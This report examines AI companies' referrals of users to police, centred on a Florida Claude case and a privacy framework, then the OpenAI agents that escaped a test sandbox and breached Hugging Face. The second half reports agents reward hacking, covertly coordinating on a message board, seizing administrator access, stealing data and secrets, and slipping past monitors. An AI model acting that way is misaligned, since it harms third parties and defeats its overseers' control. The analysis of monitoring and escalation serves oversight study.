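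The only sign of preparation in that coverage is the woman's own statement about the gun. No outlet reports that deputies found one, or that she had scouted the building or told anyone else of a plan. Police often hold back evidence before a trial, so the lack of such reports doesn't prove that she had no gun. But Sheriff Marceno wanted the public to take the case seriously, and warned people in the statement Constantin quotes that they are never truly anonymous, so he had good reason to announce a gun if deputies had found one.

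The messages were much more specific than the ones OpenAI says it found in Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account. The first message named a target and a time. The second mentioned a weapon but no target, at least in the part Dellinger quotes, so a reviewer who saw it alone might have missed whom the user was threatening.

Still, the response may have been too slow. She wrote that she would attack immediately, and she was charged four days later. The published reports don't give the times when Anthropic's staff read the messages or called the police. If she had meant the first message literally, she might have attacked before anyone read it.

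Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. That count can only cover cases that became public, since OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals between July and September.

### The case for restraint

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, partly because nobody seems to be listening. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says the woman was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. The same words in a paper diary would have stayed there. A chatbot also draws more out of people than a diary does because it answers and asks questions, so the company is reporting its customers for confidences that its own product encouraged.

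Reviewers have only the text, and angry people write many threats they never carry out. The woman wrote that she would attack at once, and 20 hours later she had not. That is some evidence that the first message was an outburst, although her claim to have bought a gun in the meantime is evidence against that.

A threat usually does harm by frightening the person who receives it. These messages could not have frightened anyone at the sheriff's office until Anthropic passed them on. Florida's law partly reflects this. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) explains that the crime requires a person to send or post the threat in a way that lets another person view it.

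Her lawyer could argue that she was writing to software. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic tells users in its privacy policy that its systems may flag what they write, and that its staff did read her messages. If that answer succeeds, the crime would depend partly on the company's monitoring, because without it no other person could have viewed the messages. Cheon and colleagues, who mention the Florida arrest as an example, say courts would have to decide separately whether words written only to an AI meet such a requirement.

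An arrest is also hard to undo. Several outlets have published the woman's name along with the charge, and those articles will still be easy to find even if a jury acquits her or prosecutors drop the case. She may have spent time in jail and lost work.

Police in Florida may charge people they don't think are dangerous, which weakens the usual reassurance that the police will sort out who is dangerous. The Okaloosa County Sheriff's Office announced two felony charges against a teenager over a social media post about schools, though it said that she did not appear to have access to weapons and that the threat "was not deemed credible".

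The office that arrested the Claude user has also arrested children over alleged threats. In 2022 it arrested a 10-year-old over a text message threatening a school shooting. WINK News' *Arrest made after school shooting threat at Patriot Elementary in Cape Coral* (2022) quotes Marceno saying the child "made a fake threat, and now he's experiencing real consequences". WINK News' *‘Shoddy’ police work led to arrest of autistic child over threat* (2021) covers a case from the year before, in which a 12-year-old with autism spent a night in jail after the office accused him of sending a threatening email. In a later case involving an adult with a rifle, the office said it takes every threat seriously, "real or fake", according to WINK News' *Threatening video message with AR style rifle* (2023).

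None of these cases involved a chatbot, and most of the threats had already caused fear because other people had received them or could see them. But the cases show what can follow when a reviewer in San Francisco calls this office. If the police treat a fake threat as a crime, a mistaken referral does much more harm than a company might assume when it sets its referral threshold.

The last argument is that referral also affects people the police never meet. If users learn that a chatbot company may report them, some will stop confiding in it, including people who need help. Cheon and colleagues cite research that found that after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, as did searches for terms that people thought might attract the government's attention. In a separate survey, most people said they would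 search more cautiously if they knew the government was watching.

This evidence is indirect, as Cheon and colleagues acknowledge. It concerns governments rather than companies, and people looking things up rather than confessing. Nobody has measured whether chatbot users said less after the Florida arrest. There was probably some effect, though, since many therapy clients hide suicidal thoughts for fear of being taken to hospital. The wrong people might also be the ones who go silent. A careful attacker and a frightened person who reads the news have the strongest reasons to stop writing to Claude, whereas someone venting at five in the morning probably isn't thinking about privacy policies.

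### The case for calling the police

A company that waits until it is certain will usually wait too long. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI waited for evidence of credible and imminent planning, and eight people died. In the Florida case, the people who worked at the sheriff's office had not agreed to bear the risk that the woman meant what she wrote. They didn't know about it and couldn't protect themselves, and only Anthropic could warn them. Some users do lose privacy when the threshold for referral is lower, but fewer people become victims.

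The reviewer's lack of information is a reason for restraint, but it is also a reason for a referral, because the police could find out whether the woman had bought a gun. In 2020 the Florida Department of Law Enforcement investigated a YouTube user over threats of a mass killing, searched his home under a warrant, and reported seizing a rifle and 126 rounds of ammunition (FDLE, 2020). Many Floridians own a rifle, so this doesn't prove that the man would have used it, but nobody could have learned from his posts that he had one.

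Defenders of restraint can accept this and still object to the felony charge that followed. Officers can question someone, look for weapons and arrange a mental health assessment without charging the person. On the published evidence, Anthropic's referral seems right. She had written about a named target, a stated time and a new gun, and it would have been hard to explain afterwards why nobody had called. The charge is harder to defend unless deputies found something they have not disclosed, because it punishes her only for what she wrote.

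### A referral as a flow of information

Cheon and colleagues base their analysis on this separation between referral and punishment. They use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that people share information in a setting with its own rules, and that passing it on violates their privacy when it breaks those rules. For example, a patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell the patient's employer.

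The theory describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the condition under which it moves, such as consent or confidentiality. If one of these changes, it is a new flow that needs its own justification. Applied to a chatbot, this gives five stages:

1. **Conversation.** The user writes to the model in order to get a reply.
2. **Detection.** The company's software examines the same words for signs of danger, so the purpose changes.
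3. **Review.** An employee reads them to decide whether to tell the police.
4. **Referral.** The police receive some or all of the conversation, perhaps with account details.
5. **Subsequent use.** Prosecutors and courts may use the conversation as evidence, and the purpose changes from preventing harm to punishing someone.

Each step looks small next to the one before it, but together they add up to a large change. Software that scans for threats isn't very different from software that answers them, and once a reviewer has read a threat, reporting it seems natural. In Florida, a woman wrote something to get a reply from Claude, and within a week the state had the same words as grounds for a prison sentence. A reason that justifies the fourth stage, such as protecting deputies, does not automatically justify the fifth.

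Cheon and colleagues' argument depends on the assumption that a company should use conversations only to provide replies unless it can justify another use. They describe this as a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. They compare chatbots with counselling, which also invites dangerous confessions, with private messages, which a provider also stores, and with public posts, which companies also monitor, and they draw mainly on the first two. Someone who saw a chatbot as more like a monitored website would demand much less of the company. The assumption seems reasonable for people who use Claude as a diary, but less so for someone asking it how to make a weapon.

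### The eight criteria

Cheon and colleagues use the rules for counselling and private messages to derive eight criteria for when a referral is justified. A company must always meet the required criteria, and it may depart from the presumptive ones only under a narrow exception it has published in advance. The recommended criteria add protection, but a referral can be justified without them.

| Criterion | What it demands | Strength |
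|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Harm that is about to happen | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | A person, place or group that is apparent from the conversation | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgement | A decision based on facts in the conversation, human review, and published factors that decide a referral | Required |
| 5. Recipient | Police for risks to others, crisis support for self-harm | Recommended |
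| 6. Minimal information | Disclosure of the types of information shared, and transfer of only what is necessary | Required |
| 7. Later use | Separate legal control over punishing the user for the conversation | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | Published criteria and procedures, and a message to the user once the danger is over | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

Cheon and colleagues depart from existing law in setting these strengths. US health privacy rules, the law on private messages and California's rules for psychotherapists all require some form of urgency before anyone breaks a confidence. Their proposal makes imminence only presumptive, because a strict rule would miss a user who describes buying a gun for an attack but gives no date. It also requires human review and a published list of deciding factors, which none of the three sets of rules does.

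They test the criteria on invented cases. A user who vents anger and writes "I want to kill them", with no means or preparation, should be encouraged to seek counselling but not reported to the police. A user who writes that they will harm a specific person tonight with a knife they own should be reported. The Florida messages are closer to the second case, although a public building is a less definite target than a named person, and the reviewers could not confirm that the user had a gun.

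Read literally, though, the criteria forbid too much. A referral must meet every required criterion to be justified, and one of them is that the company has published the facts that decide a referral. No company has done this, so none could currently justify reporting anyone, including the user with the knife. Cheon and colleagues evidently don't intend this, since they endorse that referral. The requirement makes more sense as a standard for a company's policy than as a condition on every referral, because someone in immediate danger has a claim to be warned even if the company's privacy policy is badly written.

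The seventh criterion is for legislatures. Cheon and colleagues propose that the state should need a judge's approval to punish a user for a referred conversation itself. The judge could examine whether the referral was justified and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes without this approval. In the Florida case, the judge would have wanted to know whether there was a gun. If there was none, deputies could still have gone to her home, but the state might not have been able to charge her for what she told Claude.

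This would also help companies, because reviewers could refer cases earlier if they knew that a mistaken referral would lead to nothing worse than a visit.

### What the six companies publish

Cheon and colleagues then read 27 public documents, collected in October 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. They included privacy policies, terms of service, safety notices and reports on government requests. Three of the researchers judged each company on eight points, which were the first six criteria and the two halves of the eighth. They left out the seventh because it concerns the state. The table shows their majority judgements on the four points most relevant to who gets reported and whether users can foresee it.

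| Company | Severity | Imminence | Human review before referral | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only risks to life or physical safety | Required | Stated | Criteria and procedure |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury, but also crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | One ground among several | Not stated | Situations only |
| Meta | Physical danger listed with property, fraud and other grounds | One ground among several | Not stated | Situations, and that detection can lead to the police |
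| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not mentioned | Not stated | Situations only |
| xAI | Personal safety listed with rights and property | Not mentioned | Not stated | Purposes only |
| Google | Safety listed with rights and property | Not mentioned | Not stated | Purposes only |

OpenAI does best on all four. It was the only company to state that people decide whether to make a referral, to describe the steps from a flag to a call, and to rule out sending self-harm cases to the police. The other five could therefore still report a suicidal user. In the provisions that Cheon and colleagues counted, Google and xAI don't name the police as a recipient. They reserve a right to disclose information, which could cover a referral or almost any other disclosure.

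No company published the specific facts that trigger a referral. Even OpenAI's standard, "imminent and credible", describes only a level of risk. None of the companies required that the target be identifiable or promised to tell users after reporting them. Five of the six have a policy of telling users when a government requests their data, with exceptions. A Claude user can therefore expect to be told if the police request their data, but not if Anthropic reports them on its own initiative.

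Companies have some reason to be vague, since they can't list every danger in advance and a careful attacker could exploit a precise list. Cheon and colleagues answer that a company can publish the factors it weighs, such as a target or a weapon, while keeping its detection methods secret. An attacker could still avoid mentioning a target, but one careful enough to study the policy would probably not confide in the chatbot anyway.

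Some of these companies are much more precise about alerts to families than about referrals to police. Meta has announced that a person will review every flagged chat before the company alerts a teenager's parents, at least while it improves its detection. It makes no such promise about calling the police, which can do the user far more harm. OpenAI aims to review possible alerts to a trusted contact in under an hour but sets no such target for police referrals.

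### How far to trust the comparison

The three evaluators agreed on 41 of the 48 final judgements and split two to one on the other seven. All seven splits concerned severity, minimal information or advance notice. The evaluators agreed about every company on imminence, the target, human judgement, the recipient and notice after a referral.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the evaluators had also written the paper and the guidelines they were applying. A change to those guidelines reversed OpenAI's result. OpenAI's April 2026 safety notice limits referrals to imminent risks of violence, but its privacy policy, updated in September, still allows sharing with governments to protect rights and property. The evaluators first relied on the broader policy and agreed unanimously that OpenAI had not narrowed its referrals. They then added a rule giving priority to documents specifically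 about referral, judged OpenAI again, and agreed unanimously that it had.

Both readings are defensible, and OpenAI has not stated which document governs. If the broad policies take precedence, no company limits referrals to physical danger or to imminent risks, and OpenAI keeps its lead only on human review, describing its procedure, and self-harm. The researchers report all this. Their main conclusion, that users can't tell from the documents what will get them reported, holds under either reading.

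Reporters covering the Florida arrest disagreed about which Anthropic rule led to the referral. Dellinger cited the exception for emergencies that may result in "imminent physical harm or death", while Constantin quoted the much broader clause about serious harm to people or property. Cheon and colleagues think the first provision covers only responses to government requests, but concede that it could be read more widely. Users can't be expected to know which rule applies if reporters can't agree.

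Public documents also can't show what a company does in practice. Cheon and colleagues found no statement from Anthropic that a person reviews a case before a referral, but according to the arrest report, people did review this one. A blank in the table therefore doesn't mean that a company refers cases to the police without human review, and OpenAI's fuller description doesn't prove that its staff follow it.

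The researchers suggest that others could check published criteria against known cases and transparency reports. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 would be little help. According to the Tom's Hardware article quoted by Slashdot, the report lists zero emergency requests from law enforcement and leaves out the referrals Anthropic makes itself.

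## The Hugging Face attack: warning signs from OpenAI's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, and the company could switch them off without asking anyone. In the Florida case, by contrast, Anthropic's reviewers had to decide whether a stranger's words justified calling the police. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehaving in similar ways more than six weeks before the attack.

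### The attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and turns off some of its usual safeguards to see the full extent of what a model can do. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

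The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and some started looking for the answers instead of working them out. They left notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. They also got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

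The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from the safety research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

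### The signs before the attack

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for three signs that its staff or systems noticed before the attack.

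| When | What appeared | Who or what recorded it | Who could have stopped the run | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI names nobody | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity inside the research environment | A monitoring tool, then responders | On-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI doesn't identify who decided | The staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
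| 4–5 July | The package service crashed, and agents turned out to have administrator control of it | A monitoring system, then responders | Incident responders | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |

OpenAI has explained the late May warning sign least. It has not said publicly whom the team told or whether anyone suggested a stop. It says only that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the responders on 27 June had traced their alert to a test that was using the service as a message board, so at least two groups inside OpenAI knew about the board before 5 July. Doe's lawyers similarly say that warnings about one man reached different parts of the company and that apparently nobody put them together.

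On 27 June someone read the flag and misjudged it. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a hacking test can be expected to set off security alerts, so the reviewer may have thought that tracing the alert to ExploitGym settled the matter. Reviewers face the same difficulty when a user may be writing fiction. But the test explained only the hacking, not the message board, since these agents were supposed to work separately.

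The agents had gained administrator control of the package service the day before, and they kept it for more than a week. The crash led OpenAI to discover this, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. If the agents had used the service a little less heavily, they might have kept control for longer.

OpenAI did act on the third sign. It revoked the agents' login details, blocked the route they had used and told the service's developer about the flaw. But within about a day of the tests resuming, agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had fixed the service without changing the agents, which were still attempting tasks that no model had solved. Similarly, the ban in the Tumbler Ridge case closed an account without reducing the danger from the person using it.

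Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack either, if OpenAI had restarted it two days later with the same model. The late May sign probably offered the best chance to prevent it. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a good score, and OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind this model. If a company does not act on a flag raised during training, the model may learn to repeat the flagged behaviour more often.

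Almost everything known about these signs comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so all three signs fall outside the independent review. OpenAI's two publications of 26 August also differ slightly on how much the company got wrong. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter post that they "should have".

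### How OpenAI learned of the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI models to sort through its security data. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, which agents were by then attacking. Responders searched the agents' files, found login details for Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and announced it the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive,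 Clement Delangue, told reporters he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The complaint gives a different account, alleging that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's account, its own alert came first and Hugging Face supplied the link to the break-in. The complaint's version is also too generous to OpenAI in one respect, because responders had known since 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. They already knew that the agents were out of control and needed Hugging Face only to learn how far the agents had gone.

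### California's allegations and OpenAI's answer

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, that its agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that the company withheld details of these incidents from investigators. No court has ruled on these allegations.

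OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without a definition of losing control, that number could cover dozens of serious escapes or mostly small breaches that ended within minutes. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a list of the incidents with the severity of each.

Bonta was blunter in a newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On the published evidence, "missed" is more accurate than "disregarded" or "ignored" for at least two of the three signs, because staff investigated those two and underestimated them. The late May sign might justify the harsher words, depending on what the team reported and to whom.

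*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the published reports and strengthened safeguards. His claim has some support, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. But misbehavior by other companies' agents doesn't show that OpenAI handled its own warnings well, and OpenAI has acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the attack.

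Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Penalties of that size would hardly affect OpenAI unless the court counted very many violations, so the court-ordered changes probably matter more.

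### Why it should be easier to act on agents

Most of the arguments for restraint in the earlier cases, such as protecting people's privacy and avoiding mistaken police visits to their homes, don't apply to an agent in a test.

The company also has better evidence of its agents' intentions, because many models produce a chain of thought, a written record of their reasoning as they work. OpenAI's reviewers could only guess what Jesse Van Rootselaar intended, but the agents' intentions were often in the record. One agent wrote during the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another refused to take part and described what it saw on the message board as "clearly infrastructure hacking". A chain of thought can be misleading or incomplete, but these passages would have alarmed almost any reader. OpenAI had software that could read such records, but it wasn't running on these tests.

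Stopping an agent delays work, and the person who halts a run may have to explain the delay to colleagues who want their results. OpenAI has shown that it can accept such delays. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had not caught. An OpenAI employee quoted in the newsletter thezvi called the model a "well loved system" and said the pause slowed internal progress. OpenAI published this on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

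### Why reading flags later is not enough

People who read flags after the event can learn from them, but they can't contain an agent that has already finished. For a flag to prevent harm, the delays have to fit inside the time the agent needs:

time to flag + time to review + time to stop < time the agent needs to do the harm

Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute, day and night. The agents gained high-level access across several of the company's computing clusters less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face server. Sampling transcripts once a week would have been too slow to help Hugging Face.

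OpenAI was slow to respond on 19 July even with a live alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its original challenge.

The alert arrived just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, which can't have helped. The alert of 5 July also came on a Sunday, and 27 June was a Saturday. Agents keep running at weekends, so a company that relies on people to stop them needs someone awake and authorised to do so at all hours. Hugging Face, which was attacked mostly over a weekend, has since changed its own system to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

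The speed of the attack only partly excuses the failure to stop it. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July but didn't extract data from Hugging Face's servers until early on 11 July. If a monitor had flagged the first step and a person had taken the flag seriously, that person would have had three days to stop the agents. An automatic stop would have been most useful once the agents were inside the servers.

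### What an automatic stop would cost

Software can stop an agent in seconds, but it will also stop harmless ones. Long tasks make this worse, because every action is another chance for a false alarm. If *f* is the chance that a monitor wrongly flags a harmless action, and a task takes *n* actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a harmless task of 10,000 actions, with invented rates and on the assumption that the errors are independent.

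| False alarms per harmless action | Harmless tasks stopped at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

Even a monitor that wrongly flags only one action in 10,000 would interrupt most long tasks. Researchers would soon want to raise its threshold or restart interrupted runs without checking them, a form of alert fatigue.

But a false alarm can do little harm if the software pauses an agent instead of deleting its work, because a person can then check the alarm and let the agent continue. Suppose that only one alarm in 1,000 is real and that each false one pauses an agent for 30 minutes. The company would lose about 500 agent-hours for every real danger it stopped. Losing that time is worthwhile if it prevents an attack on another company, and it does far less harm than 999 mistaken police visits would. Pausing a large training run for half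 an hour is a bigger loss, because it may leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

A company can reduce false alarms by reserving automatic stops for actions that a harmless agent should never take. For example, an agent in a sandbox without internet access has no good reason to be online, so a stop triggered by that should rarely be a mistake. Software could pass more ambiguous behaviour to a person. OpenAI is planning tiers of this kind but has published no false-alarm rate for its monitors, so outsiders can't tell how much it could safely automate.

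### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For its newer Astra-class models, the requirement also covers other tool use. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour.

OpenAI now expects the people it pages to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a sufficient reason under the new rule. An hour could still pass between detection and a pause, and in that time agents working at the pace of the July attack would take more than 160 actions. OpenAI is also working on software to end tests when nobody answers a page, and eventually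 wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

The changes to authority are less definite. OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Responders can already end the experiments they are paged about. The power to approve a restart may matter as much as the power to stop a run, given what happened after 7 July. But OpenAI doesn't say in its August publications who holds either power, and it describes much of the new procedure as work in progress.

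A company can also fail to stop a model completely after ordering it shut down. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The company is building tools to find and halt tests by type of agent or task, which should help.

OpenAI also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold, according to an interview with Sam Altman quoted in thezvi. Altman said the company had moved a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems. These steps took much more time and computing power than stopping one test in June would have.

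OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents described what they were doing. But the company made this estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

Paging someone also leaves that person to judge whether the alert needs escalating. The staff on call on 27 June might have satisfied the new 30-minute rule by deciding that the alert was just the expected result of a hacking test. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that require escalation would make that harder, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which those staff had already found.

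## What unanswered alerts did in child protection, medicine, banking and policing

OpenAI's new rules for its agents still depend on what the person who answers a page decides to do. Hospitals, banks and police forces have relied on people to respond to alerts for decades, and some have measured the results. Their experience helps to test the idea that unanswered flags create false assurance. This idea combines three claims: people ignore or dismiss many alerts, having an alert system makes people take fewer other precautions, and outsiders trust an organisation more because it detects danger. The evidence is good for the first claim but much thinner for the other two.

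### Doctors override most drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can usually override the warning with a click or two. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

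Experts who checked those overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors often knew that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, or planned to watch for side effects. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of nurses' work, warns against treating an override as proof of fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may have been a duplicate. Likewise, if an AI company's reviewers dismissed 95% of flags, the reviewers could be careless or the classifier could be poor, and nobody could tell which without checking the cases.

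There is good evidence that people respond less to alerts when they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, which suggests that the problem was the number of alerts rather than familiarity with them.

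If the extra reminders caused all of that drop, and the drop stayed constant, *n* reminders per visit would produce *n* × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ times as many acceptances as a single reminder. That is 1.4 times as many with two reminders and about 1.5 times with three, but only 1.2 times with five. Beyond three, each new reminder would reduce the total number that clinicians acted on. The real effect is probably smaller, because sicker patients generate more reminders and also leave doctors less time to deal with those reminders.

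*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear, and 30 of those studies found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes turned them off on purpose.

There is strong evidence that flags go unread at one AI company, Anthropic, where people read only about 50 of the 100,000 agent transcripts that its monitors flag each week. The evidence of alert fatigue at AI companies is weaker. It comes mainly from Anthropic's engineers, who approved commands without much checking. No company has published how often its safety reviewers dismiss flags or how often those dismissals are mistaken.

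### Child abuse reports that police cannot rank

US platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but they don't have to look for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that tries to locate the user before it sends a case to the police. This system is the closest existing model for AI companies routinely reporting their users.

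Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and the platforms. NCMEC had received 36.2 million reports in 2023, and officers were overwhelmed. The researchers concluded that the main problem was telling which reports were most important, rather than the volume. Two reports of a single uploaded image can look identical, although one leads nowhere and the other leads to someone who is abusing a child.

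One report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer told the researchers that many big cases come from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. A former officer remembered having time to investigate such reports when there were fewer. Many now go uninvestigated, so police may never learn which ones would have led to big cases.

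Poor reports make the ranking harder. Platforms often left important fields blank or filled them in wrongly. In 40% of the usable reports that contained files and went to regional police task forces, nobody at the company had looked at any of the files. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the police need a warrant to open such files. At the time, platforms had to keep the material for only 90 days, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* notes that they had often deleted it by the time officers asked for more.

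Estimates of how many reports to the task forces lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in his state led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child being blackmailed. Many reports concern old images that people shared as a joke or in outrage, which may partly explain the low figures. Nobody knows how many arrests would follow if police investigated every report. The study relies on interviews, and the platforms that agreed to talk were probably among the more conscientious, so it is much better evidence of why reports go unanswered than of how often they should have been answered.

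The REPORT Act has since fixed part of this. It requires platforms to keep reported material for a year (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*) and widened the duty to report to cover the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. Reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024. Coffren (2025) told the Senate that a new reporting feature explained part of the fall, and Meta (2026) describes grouping copies of the same viral content into a single report. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025 and states that more than 10% of those from companies still lacked enough information to work out where the offence happened.

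### A million reports from Amazon

Reports to NCMEC that involved generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. The table gives the breakdown from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| What the report concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Material that Amazon's scans flagged in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file with AI, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
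| A link to AI that the report did not explain | over 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing prompts to try to make abuse images | over 30,000 |
| Material that companies reported finding in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse images | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

In January 2026, The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quoted an NCMEC official who complained that Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from. Without knowing the source, NCMEC could not trace the material or get it taken down. This looked like false assurance, because Amazon had detected a million images of abuse but reported them in a form nobody could use.

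But Amazon (2026) told the Senate that its staff had later reviewed all 1,098,047 reports and found no abuse in 99.6% of them. Amazon retracted all but the 4,376 real reports. Because the reports had lacked detail, NCMEC couldn't check them and tell Amazon that they were wrong.

Other AI companies also sent reports that left out details police need, even though a company can know a good deal about its users. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC could originally use fewer than 10% of the 135,000 reports it received from xAI, because they contained so little about the user. NCMEC also lists the company behind Character.AI among those whose reports mostly lacked a location.

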